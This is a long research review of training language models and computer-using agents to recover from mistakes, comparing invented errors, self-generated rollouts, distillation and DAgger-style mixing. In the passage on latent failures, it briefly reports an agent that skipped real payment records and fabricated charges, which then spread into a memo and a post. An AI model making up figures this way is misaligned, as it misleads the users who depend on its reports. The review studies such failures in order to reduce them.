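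Ye and colleagues' results show a similar gap. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a quantity was ready to calculate. It was right 99% of the time, but it flagged only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. An earlier part of the same series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that many mistakes are systematic, because the model's internal state already marks the quantity as ready when it isn't. When Ye and colleagues had software redo each sentence that the probe flagged, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect error detector improved accuracy much more.

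### Admitting a mistake and repeating it

Wu and colleagues' models sometimes wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then wrote the same wrong step again. The training format helps explain this, because the admission doesn't include what was wrong, so little in it would lead the model to calculate differently the second time. Redoing the step as the model normally would will usually correct an inserted error but is likely to repeat a natural one.

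Adding randomness to the choice of tokens hardly changed the correction rates. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned one circuit for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to revise the calculation. They leave testing this to future work.

The paper is inconsistent about how common the repetition is. According to its results section, Qwen repeated the error in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error in multiplication. According to its discussion section, models that recognise an error without correcting it almost always repeat it. Qwen failed to correct 60% of the natural errors, so it repeated 15% of them. It recognised 78% and corrected 40%, which leaves 38% that it recognised but didn't correct. Repetition can therefore explain at most about two-fifths of those failures, and in the others the model must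 have written a different wrong step.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (November 2026), a small study, also found that learning to predict corrections isn't enough for models to recover from errors. A teacher model, given the solution, continued partial solutions that contained an error. The study then trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the continuations that a checker had verified. These models got steadily better at predicting corrections that weren't in their training data, but after 48 updates they solved fewer problems from a flawed start than models trained with the standard version of the method. This is weak evidence because the test had only 20 to 25 questions, most of which the original models already got right.

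### Why the two studies disagree

Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used the same basic format, but almost everything else was different.

| | Ye and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | untrained model | existing language model |
| Amount of training text | 39–52 billion tokens | at most about 41 million tokens |
| Typical error | starting on a quantity too early | a wrong sum or Sudoku move |
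| What a correction takes | picking another quantity | getting the same sum right, or finding a better move |

The token counts implied by the two papers' training settings differ by a factor of about a thousand, which could explain much of the disagreement by itself. Full fine-tuning on tens of billions of tokens worked for Ye and colleagues, but nobody has tried it on the multiplication task.

The kind of error probably matters too. In the word problems, the model recovers from a false start by abandoning a quantity, working out something else and coming back to it later. The false start contains no wrong number, and there are often several good alternatives. To recover from a wrong sum, the model has to get right the same calculation it just got wrong. Invented errors are also easier to match to the model's own in the word problems, because a problem has a limited number of quantities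 and random false starts soon include the ones the model would make. Wrong sums are harder to match because which ones a model gets wrong depends on the particular digits.

Model size is unlikely to be the reason, since the smaller models gained more. Ye and colleagues measured only whether complete solutions were correct, so their models may recognise natural errors as badly as Wu's did and still gain from the training in some other way.

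*RetrySQL* (2025) applies the same go-back marker to database queries. This task is closer to practical use because a query, like a word problem, lets the model pick a different next step.

### Recognition as a filter

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) leave the correction to search software in *Step Back to Leap Forward*. Their task is Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target, such as 4 × (7 + 5 − 6) = 24. Half of the 500,000 training examples are correct solutions. The other half begin a solution, take a wrong step and end with a marker for backtracking. The wrong step is masked.

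In use, the software samples many continuations and sets aside those with the marker. It can then go back one step from some of these and try again. Finally it returns the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability. These are the percentages of problems solved by two Llama 3.2 models:

| Training and use | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, one attempt | 28.6 | 34.0 |
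| With backtracking examples, one attempt | 28.9 | 27.6 |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, no going back | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, one step back | 73.5 | 64.1 |

In a single attempt, the backtracking examples did not help the smaller model and harmed the larger one. The reported gain of over 40 points requires the search, but most of it remains when the software never backtracks, so the marker seems to work mainly as a filter that discards bad candidates. Taking more samples can't explain the whole gain, because picking the best of eight with a separate scoring model reached only 41.3% with the smaller model.

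This supports training on invented errors. A program wrote the wrong steps used in training, but the filter rejects candidates that the model wrote itself. At least some of the skill at recognising errors must have carried over to the model's own mistakes, unless the final choice by probability accounts for most of the effect. Yang and colleagues don't separate the two. They did find that training the smaller model on the correct solutions from its own searches raised its single-attempt accuracy by about 40 points in one round.

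Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, inserted no errors at all. They had Qwen2.5 models solve maths problems and then used reinforcement learning to reward them only for judging correctly whether their own answers were right. Half of the answers in each batch were right and half were wrong. The models also got better at solving problems, about as much as with the usual rewards for correct answers:

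| Model size | Accuracy, rewarded for solving | Accuracy, rewarded for judging | Tokens per answer, solving | Tokens per answer, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems. The models trained to judge recovered significantly more often than the original models, while those trained to solve recovered only slightly more often. So training on a model's own mistakes helped it recover from synthetic ones. In Wu's experiments, training on synthetic mistakes had done little to help models recover from mistakes that arose naturally, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues tested recovery only on synthetic mistakes, so we don't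 know how often their models correct their own.

### Wrong reasoning with no correction

Training on solutions with mistakes can help even when nobody corrects the mistakes, which makes it harder to say where the gains come from.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving the path, the model wrote out a record of a search by A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A second dataset paired each maze with its correct path but with the search record of a different maze.

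A model trained on the paths alone solved 10.0% of test mazes. A model trained with the right search records solved 79.9%, and one trained with the swapped records solved 83.3%. When models were trained and tested on more open, cave-like mazes, the right records led to 56.2% accuracy and the swapped ones to 89.1%. As the share of swapped records grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning. The extra text may also help just by giving the model more computation before it answers.

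Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran a similar experiment with a large pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,600 long solutions from a reasoning model, after damaging the solutions in various ways. The figures are averages over four sets of maths problems.

| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
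| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers gave two-thirds of the gain from training on correct ones. Most of the difference came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where the model trained on wrong answers solved three fewer. The order of the steps mattered much more than whether the answer was right.

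These wrong solutions still contain many correct steps and many corrections, because they come from a reasoning model that often stops, rechecks a step and tries another approach. Li and colleagues suggest that examples of handling errors and dead ends are important. Their result therefore shows only that a model can learn to correct itself from solutions that reach the wrong answer, not that corrections are useless.

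Replacing steps hurt here, while swapping whole search records helped in the mazes. A swapped record is still a complete and orderly search, but the steps of a solution pieced together from different problems don't follow from one another. The fine-tuned model produced similarly disjointed solutions, for example by announcing a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Later work supports the finding that correctness matters less than one would expect, within limits. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared 22,222 correct solutions with 25,778 incorrect ones and found that the incorrect ones brought most of the improvement, in science and coding as well as maths. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), accuracy fell steadily once more than 25% of the training data consisted of solutions that a model had written to be completely flawed.

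A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that 31.6% of the correct answers to its hardest problems came with faulty written reasoning, even though the model had trained only on valid reasoning. The paper warns that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its written trace is faulty.

A comparison with error-free data therefore can't show that a model has learned to correct itself. In Wu's Sudoku results, for example, Qwen gained about 10 points but recognised only 8% of natural errors. Even if all the clean-trained model's solutions had contained an error, immediate corrections at that rate would have added at most 8 points. At least part of the gain must have come from something else, probably from making fewer mistakes in the first place.

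The same may be true of the word problems. A false start followed by the marker gives the model direct evidence that a quantity isn't ready, which error-free solutions never do, and this could improve its first choice at each step. But corrections could also explain the gain, since fewer than 0.3 retries per problem would still be enough to correct the 14 in 100 problems that the model gained at r = 0.2. Blocking the marker while the model writes would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy on the 23-operation problems then fell back towards 78%, the gain would have come from corrections, and if it stayed above 90%, from better first attempts.

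## Are a model's own mistakes worth more than invented ones?

Wu and colleagues blamed their weak results on a mismatch between invented mistakes and the model's own, but they never tested this by training a model on its own mistakes. Qiu and colleagues compared the two with their search tool, which improved most when it practised on mistakes it was still making. Invented mistakes brought a little over half of that gain, and mistakes collected once from an earlier version of the tool brought only slightly more.

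### Six training sets for one search tool

The tool is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It learns to give a question an embedding similar to those of the passages that help answer it. The passage embeddings stay fixed. At every step, the tool embeds the question together with everything it has retrieved so far, then retrieves the passage whose embedding is most similar.

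A question from one of the test sets asks who voices the title character of the animated series in which Kuvira appears. Answering it requires the passages on Kuvira, on the series (*The Legend of Korra*) and on its title character, Korra. If the tool retrieves the passage on Kuvira and then one about a different series, the wrong passage stays in the query, which may then resemble other passages about the wrong series.

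The target is still the earliest missing gold passage, which here is *The Legend of Korra*. The training program compares it with a sample of wrong passages. If s is the similarity between the query and a passage, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(s of target / 0.05) / Σ exp(s / 0.05)]

where the sum runs over the target and the wrong passages. With a single wrong passage in the sample, a lead of 0.05 in similarity gives the target a probability of 0.73. The sum leaves out the passage on Korra, because it is also still missing.

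Qiu and colleagues trained every version of the tool on about 4,700 states. Half had gold histories, and only the other half differed between versions. To make the synthetic histories, they chose wrong passages from the 100 that the untrained tool ranked highest and inserted them at random positions. The other non-gold states were ones the tool had reached in its own rollouts. The scores below cover the tool's five top-ranked passages for each of 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue dataset.

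| Other half of the training states | Share of gold passages found | Questions with all gold passages found |
|---|---|---|
| Gold histories | 69.9% | 44.6% |
| Synthetic mistakes, inserted once | 72.1% | 47.9% |
| Synthetic mistakes, inserted afresh for every pass | 71.9% | 47.1% |
| One set of rollouts, same states throughout | 71.8% | 48.4% |
| One set of rollouts, new sample for every pass | 71.8% | 47.0% |
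| New rollouts for every pass | 74.2% | 50.5% |

The third and fifth rows are controls for variety, because new rollouts give the tool different states in every pass through the data, which might help by itself. Drawing new synthetic mistakes for every pass didn't help, and neither did drawing new samples from the old rollouts.

The old rollouts came from a different version of the tool, one that had already finished training on gold histories, whereas every version in the table was trained from scratch. Only the last row contains mistakes made by the version in training, so its lead may come both from the mistakes being its own and from their being recent.

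There is a third possibility. The synthetic histories matched the rollouts in the total number of wrong passages, but not in the number for each question or each pass. Real rollouts go wrong more often on hard questions, and presumably less often as the tool improves. A rule could imitate both patterns without using the tool's actual mistakes. Qiu and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap it would close.

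### How much of the ranking is noise?

Each row in the table comes from a single training run with the same random seed, and one percentage point is only ten questions. With five other seeds, the version with new rollouts found all gold passages for 49.3% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The run in the table was therefore lucky, and using the five-seed average would cut its lead over synthetic mistakes from 2.6 points to 1.4. The results in the other rows may also be too high or too low.

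The controls also suggest that differences of about a point mean little. Resampling seemed to lower the score by 0.8 points with synthetic mistakes and by 1.4 with old rollouts, although there is no obvious reason for more variety to hurt. The half-point difference between synthetic mistakes and old rollouts is therefore no evidence that either is better, and the synthetic mistakes were slightly ahead on the share of gold passages found.

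The advantage of new rollouts is more secure. Their five-seed average for the share of gold passages found is 73.5%, still higher than any other row. Qiu and colleagues also tested the tool, without further training, on two sets of 300 harder questions that need up to eight passages. These are the percentages of questions for which all gold passages were among the first ten:

| Other half of the training states | HotpotQA-Long | 2Wiki-Long |
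|---|---|---|
| Gold histories | 22.3% | 24.3% |
| One set of rollouts | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| New rollouts for every pass | 28.0% | 34.7% |

On HotpotQA-Long, training on the old rollouts barely improved scores, while training on the new ones raised them by more than five points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.9 points between seeds. The gap on 2Wiki-Long is less certain because scores there varied by 5.2 points between seeds. The comparison didn't include synthetic mistakes, so we can't tell whether they would have helped more than the old rollouts.

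New rollouts take little time for this tool. Training took 37 minutes with gold histories and 60 minutes with new rollouts, plus the time to train the version that supplied the first set of rollouts. The case for synthetic mistakes is stronger where a single rollout takes minutes or could damage a robot.

### The same states for every version

A better search tool makes fewer mistakes, so it reaches easier states. To compare versions fairly, Qiu and colleagues had three of them choose the next passage in the same 3,403 states, all reached by the version trained on gold histories. The table shows how often each version picked a missing gold passage.

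| Wrong passages in the history | Trained on gold histories | Trained on old rollouts | Trained on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Almost all of the gain from training on rollouts came after mistakes, whereas a generally better search tool would also have succeeded more often with clean histories. The gain therefore grows along the chain. When each version ran on its own, new rollouts raised the success rate by only one or two points at the first two steps, but from 27.7% to 38.7% at the third and from 15.2% to 23.1% at the fourth.

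The test is somewhat unfair to the version trained on gold histories, because that version made the mistakes in these states itself and probably already handled those questions poorly. Qiu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, on 3,352 states reached by the version trained on new rollouts. That version still did better, with 33.5% against 26.1% after one wrong passage, but after two or more its lead was 4 points, down from about 15 in the first test.

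Deleting the wrong passages had already shown that they harm the original tool, apart from the difficulty of the questions. Qiu and colleagues ran this deletion test on the retrained tool too, with the same 1,358 states:

| Training | With the wrong passages | After deleting them | Harm done by the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold histories | 20.8% | 32.1% | 11.3 points |
| New rollouts | 33.1% | 35.3% | 2.2 points |

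Training on new rollouts removed most of the harm done by the wrong passages. The retrained tool did slightly better with those passages still in its query than the original tool did without them. It beat the original by 12.3 points when the passages were left in and by 3.2 points when they were deleted. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from being less easily misled, and the rest from handling histories with gaps in them.

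One way to limit the damage without retraining is to keep several candidate chains and choose the best one at the end. With four chains, the version trained on gold histories found all the evidence for 46.3% of questions, up from 44.6% with one. This took 13 queries per question instead of 4 and still fell short of the 50.5% that the retrained tool reached with a single chain.

The gain could also have come from the negatives, the wrong passages used in the loss. The training program draws them from the 100 passages that the untrained tool ranks highest for the query. A history with a mistake changes the query and therefore the negatives, which might be more instructive. So Qiu and colleagues trained both versions again with the same pool of negatives for every state of a question. New rollouts now raised the share of questions with all gold passages from 45.0% to 48.8%, a gain of 3.8 points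 instead of 5.9. So most of the benefit comes from the histories, though the negatives may account for about a third.

### What invented mistakes leave out

Wu and colleagues' generator could produce over 95% of the natural multiplication errors they checked, yet models trained on its errors often failed to correct natural ones. An error of the right type can still appear in the wrong place. When the search tool picks a wrong passage, that passage resembles the current query, so it fits the tool's existing error. The next query then tends to move further in the same direction. A passage inserted at a random position is plausible for the question, but it lacks this connection to the surrounding steps.

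Early on, Wu and colleagues asked a language model to write more natural errors, but the errors it wrote were often implausible or labeled as mistakes in the text itself.

An inserted error also lacks consequences, because in many training sets the correction follows at once or the rest of the history continues as if nothing had happened. Real errors can do damage long before anyone notices. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 619 failed runs by six AI agents that operate a computer. In one run, an agent assigned to check a user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting the post would not have fixed the memo or recovered the real figures.

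Hu and colleagues put each agent back into its own failed runs, where errors had stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7% of the states and GPT 5.5 in 21.7%, while none of the four other models exceeded 12%. The agents could see only the latest 20 screenshots. When they resumed a run 25 steps after the error, the screenshot showing it was gone, and no agent recovered. More training on successful runs raised one model's success on ordinary tasks from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on errors that the next step corrects gives a model no practice in finding errors it can no longer see.

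Finally, a fixed set of mistakes goes out of date as the model trains. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) measured this in on-policy distillation. The student model wrote eight answers to each of 48 questions, then trained on new rollouts with guidance from a teacher model. After 40 updates, more than 99% of the beginnings sampled from the old answers had become less likely under the student model.

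This figure exaggerates the problem, because a model can stop writing one exact sentence and still make the same kind of mistake. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also treats old rollouts as stale, but the old beginnings here were still useful for training. The gap between the student's and teacher's predictions on them had shrunk from 0.774 to 0.448 but hadn't closed, so the student had more to learn from them. In longer-budget runs, training on the initial student's rollouts even had an advantage.

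The common sources of mistakes can be put in order by how closely they resemble what the model currently gets wrong:

| Source of the mistakes | Fit the steps before them | Include later consequences | Keep up with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | no | no | no |
| A rule that imitates common errors | sometimes | rarely | no |
| Another model that writes errors | usually | rarely | only if it learns too |
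| Failed runs by other agents | yes | yes | no |
| The model's own old rollouts | yes | yes | for a while |
| The model's own current rollouts | yes | yes | yes |

The results so far support the order at the two ends of this scale. Random words improved the 2015 image captions less than the model's own words did, and current rollouts worked best in the search tool. The order in the middle is much less certain.

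### An opponent that writes the mistakes

A model can learn to invent mistakes that work on its current self. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, have one model play two roles, a polluter that inserts errors and a solver that has to cope with them. Their method, GASP, works as follows:

1. Choose a maths problem that the model solved in four tries out of four, and take one of its correct solutions.
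2. Cut the solution off at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. The polluter rewrites the next tenth or so to include a false statement in the same style.
3. The solver continues from the altered text.
4. Reward the solver if its final answer is right, and the polluter if it is wrong.

The two roles take turns, with five updates each. As the solver improves, the polluter has to find errors that still mislead it.

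At first the solver almost never recovers, so it has little to learn from. Training compares 64 attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴. For p = 0.001 this is about 6%, so about 94% of the time all 64 attempts fail and the comparison is useless.

Li and colleagues therefore added an easier exercise. The model sees both the correct and the altered text and writes a short repair, then learns to write that repair from the altered text alone. For one model, this raised recovery from 34.4% to 95.6% on problems the model could normally solve. With repairs written by GPT-5, recovery reached only 52.7%.

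To explain this, Li and colleagues derive an estimate of how much a small training step on a repair improves the solver. The estimated improvement is proportional to the probability the solver already assigns to the repair, so a repair in the model's own words helps more than an unfamiliar one. This assumes that both repairs produce gradients of similar size, but unlikely text usually produces larger ones. The result is still useful to anyone inventing mistakes, because where the correction comes from can matter as much as where the error does.

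The main results use errors that GPT-5 wrote, in school maths problems that the model being tested normally solves. Li and colleagues also tested each model on its own mistakes. They showed it a wrong solution it had written, told it the solution was wrong and asked for a new one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after GASP.

| Model | GPT-5's errors, before | GPT-5's errors, after | Own wrong solutions, before | Own wrong solutions, after |
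|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 | 95.6 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 98.2 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 98.7 | 4.2 | 10.7 |

The models' recovery rate on inserted errors rose above 95%, but they still corrected few of their own errors. Part of the reason is that the test on their own errors uses only problems the model got wrong, and some of these may be too hard for it. The problems a model still gets wrong after training are probably also harder than those it got wrong before. Ordinary accuracy rose too, from 58.7% to 70.3% in the first model and from 84.9% to 93.7% in the last, and some of this gain may come from mistakes that the models now correct as they go. Even so, a high recovery rate on inserted errors doesn't show how well a model handles its own.

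The starting rates of 12–15% are also surprisingly low. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still solved 63% of logic problems after one wrong step. Those experiments used different problems and errors, but GASP's improvement might be smaller on another test.

Li and colleagues also compared the learning polluter with two simpler sources of errors. These results cover all the school maths problems, including those the models couldn't solve without interference.

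| Source of errors in training | Recovery across the four models |
|---|---|
| A polluter that never learns | 23–40% |
| GPT-5 | 74–83% |
| A polluter that learns with the solver | 79–86% |

Training on GPT-5's errors worked nearly as well as training on the learning polluter's, although GPT-5 didn't adapt to the solver. Good invented errors may therefore be enough, and adapting them to the solver may add only three to five points. But GPT-5 also wrote the errors in the test, which favours the models that trained on its errors. The comparison doesn't include the models' own wrong solutions, where an adaptive polluter might matter more.

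*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that call other software. It argues that a fixed set of errors stops matching the model's mistakes as they change during training, so it simulates errors during training instead.

### Mistakes borrowed from other agents

For agents that operate a computer, the failed runs of other agents supply many real mistakes. Bu, Liu and colleagues used such runs to test and train agents in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026). Their term "policy-induced errors" refers to mistakes that result from an agent's own actions, as distinct from pop-ups, attacks and other disturbances.

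The test draws on about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents. Experts marked the step that caused each failure and fixed any unrelated mistakes before it. The test replays each run up to the error, or one, three or five steps beyond it, and then another agent takes over. OpenCUA-32B completed 37.2% of the tasks when it took over one step after the error and 25.9% when it took over five steps after it.

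Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. Several agents recovered on average 43.1% of the time after clicking the wrong button, but only 12.7% of the time after working on the wrong file or the wrong part of a document. Existing training data contained mostly slips that are visible at once, such as wrong clicks, and few of the planning errors that real agents make and notice only later.

Bu and colleagues had three agents attempt 20,000 tasks to produce better data. To provoke new mistakes, their program went back to points in successful runs where an agent was likely to go wrong and had it try again. In failed runs, a language model located the error and gave advice, and an agent continued from there using it. Loss masking kept the trained model from learning the wrong steps.

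In a controlled comparison, Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of 100,000 steps. In three of the sets, a tenth of the steps showed an agent or a person noticing and correcting a mistake. OSWorld is a standard set of computer tasks that agents start from the beginning.

| Training data | Recovery after an error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Human runs, no corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
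| Human runs, corrections of human mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human runs, corrections of agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' runs, corrections of agents' mistakes | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Replacing human mistakes with agents' mistakes raised recovery by 8 points. The human mistakes were real, but people go wrong in different ways from software. The gain supports the idea that mistakes should resemble the model's own, not just be real.

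But the result has several limits. The corrections also came from different sources, since people made one set and an agent with advice made the other. The recovery test favors the new data because some of its failed runs came from the same families of agents that produced that data. On OSWorld, a fairer test in this respect, the gain was only 2.7 points. None of the four sets contained synthetic mistakes, so the study can't show that real ones are better. The model being trained was also not one of the three agents that made the mistakes, so it wasn't learning from its own.

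Another experiment supports the point about later consequences. Bu and colleagues limited how many steps the recoveries in the training data could take, while keeping the amount of data the same. A model trained without any corrections recovered in 12.1% of cases. Recoveries of up to two steps raised this to 15.5%, those of up to five steps to 20.7%, and removing the limit to 22.1%. Examples that end right after the mistake would have missed much of the benefit, but allowing recoveries longer than five steps added little.

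When corrections made up 30% of the data instead of 10%, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections at all. Even the final models sometimes corrected things that weren't wrong. In one task, an agent mistook a half-loaded web page for the wrong page and went back twice. The runs that produced the data took 16 days and cost about $48,000.

### Own mistakes need a reliable oracle

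The search tool had an unusual advantage because its list of gold passages gives a correct next step in every state. When Qiu and colleagues trained it only on its own rollouts, it did only 1.2 points worse than when they mixed in gold histories. The 2015 captioning model, which had no such source of correct next steps, did very poorly when it trained only on its own words.

In distillation, the teacher model serves as the oracle, but a student's poor history can make its guidance worse. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) kept the teacher the same and changed only which model wrote the histories. When the teacher handled the student's histories well, as in search tasks, histories from the teacher's own runs worked about as well as the student's. When the gap between the two models was large, the teacher's histories worked better. A student's own mistakes match what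 it will encounter in use, but they are less useful for training if the teacher can't provide a good next step.

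## What does training agents on the situations they reach themselves achieve?

In each turn, an AI agent takes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the result to its history. One bad edit early on can spoil the rest of the run, so agents should benefit from practice in the states their own actions lead to. But this practice is only useful if the agent also gets a good training signal in those states. The signal often comes from a larger model, called the teacher, in which case the agent is called the student.

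### Four recipes

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses four common agent training methods as versions of one loss. In the table, p is the probability the student gives to an action in the current state, and q is the teacher's probability for the same action.

| Recipe | Who controls the runs | Whose actions the student trains on | Loss per action |
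|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert runs | teacher | teacher's | −log p |
| Reinforcement learning | student | student's | −A × log p |
| On-policy distillation | student | student's | −log(q/p) × log p |
| DAgger-style mixing | both, in turns | teacher's | −log p |

Imitation and DAgger use the same loss and differ only in the states they train on. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation use the same states and actions and differ only in the weight that multiplies log p, which the training program treats as a constant.

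In reinforcement learning, the weight A measures how much better a run ended than other attempts at the same task. Every action in the run gets the same weight, so the weight doesn't identify which action was wrong. If all the attempts fail, A is zero and the student learns nothing. GASP's repair exercise addresses this problem.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token the student writes. Suppose the student in the running sum gives the correct total, 11, a probability of 0.6 and the wrong total, 12, a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If the student writes 12, the weight is log(0.01/0.4), or −3.7, and training makes 12 much less likely. If it writes 11, the weight is +0.5. The average over the student's own choices, with the sign reversed, is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student is from the teacher:

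KL = Σ p × log(p/q) = 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 3.7 ≈ 1.2

It is zero when the two models agree.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), a report from Thinking Machines Lab, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves.

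In DAgger, the teacher writes its own action for every state the student reaches instead of only grading the student's action, so the student can learn a better action that it would never have tried. DAgger also works with commercial models that return only text, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities.

### Teacher and student take turns

Li and colleagues trained agents to fix bugs in real software projects. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. In each of five rounds, the students attempted 512 tasks. As in DAgger, the program chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted in each turn, and the teacher supplied every training target. In a second version, the student acted for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher finished the run.

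The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug reports. Li and colleagues used 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Imitation of successful expert runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
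| Random turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Random turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or 18 and 17 tasks. Either lead could be due to chance, since the difference between two independent scores on this many tasks has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the results don't include the variation between training runs. Random turns came first at both sizes and on 100 tasks held out from the training set, which is more convincing than either lead alone. The comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which had only 293 training tasks instead of 2,338.

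The teacher controlled most of the turns, even though the aim was to train on states the student reached itself. It controlled every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% from the third round on. Even at 60%, the chance that the student controlled ten given turns in a row was only 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The student therefore practised mostly after short stretches of its own actions, before its mistakes could do much damage. In the original DAgger, the expert's share usually falls to zero.

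Li and colleagues also tested whether their method reduces covariate shift, the name for exposure bias in imitation learning. They let the smaller student attempt 100 tasks alone and measured how far it diverged from the teacher, using reverse KL divergence, in the states it reached. With imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued. With either kind of mixing, it stayed near 0.10.

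On-policy distillation minimises this divergence directly, but the divergence was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 training examples. At that point the student solved 13% of 100 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for both kinds of mixing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the student's early runs, which often go wrong before they reach situations worth training on.

Much of the improvement with any teacher came simply from submitting a solution more often. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model submitted one in only 52% of its runs, while all the teacher-trained versions did so in at least 97%. Li and colleagues report that repetitive loops caused 44% of the remaining non-submissions after on-policy distillation, but that was only about seven runs, too few to say much about loops.

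The paper lists the cost of the teacher as a limitation but gives no figure. If a run takes 40 turns, its 2,560 runs need about 100,000 teacher actions. Over the five rounds, about 28% of these actions are targets for turns the student takes. The rest would be needed even if the teacher did the tasks alone. On-policy distillation takes less teacher time per turn, because a model can score finished text much faster than it can write its own.

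### Weak students and unreliable teachers

The trouble with early runs is known as the cold-start problem. *JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear test because it compares several kinds of run with the same expert and the same basic loss. The students learned everyday tasks in phone apps (AppWorld) and office tasks in business software (AutomationBench). In every row of this table, the student learned to imitate the expert's actions. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

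| Who controlled the training runs | AppWorld, 2 billion parameters | AppWorld, 9 billion | AutomationBench, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 32.1 | 77.4 | 17.8 |
| Student | 17.2 | 77.8 | 13.4 |
| Either, at random | 35.6 | 77.0 | 21.0 |

Training only on the student's own runs worked about as well as training on the expert's runs when the student was fairly competent, and much worse when it wasn't. Before training, the larger model solved 25% of AppWorld tasks and 4% of AutomationBench tasks, while the small model solved almost no AppWorld tasks. A student that always fails halfway through a task never practises the second half, however good the expert's advice is. Randomly mixing student and expert turns avoids this because the expert's turns get the run further into the task.

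The first row includes only successful expert runs, while the other two rows include failures. Filtering out the failures made little difference on AppWorld, where unfiltered expert runs gave 32.1% and 77.9%.

The teacher can also become less accurate when it continues from states the student reached. In a test in *O²PD* (2026), a teacher with 4 billion parameters solved 85.8% of a set of maths problems by itself, and a student with 1.7 billion solved 73.8%. When the teacher finished solutions the student began, its accuracy fell as the student's part grew longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked drop in accuracy for solutions in which the student went wrong.

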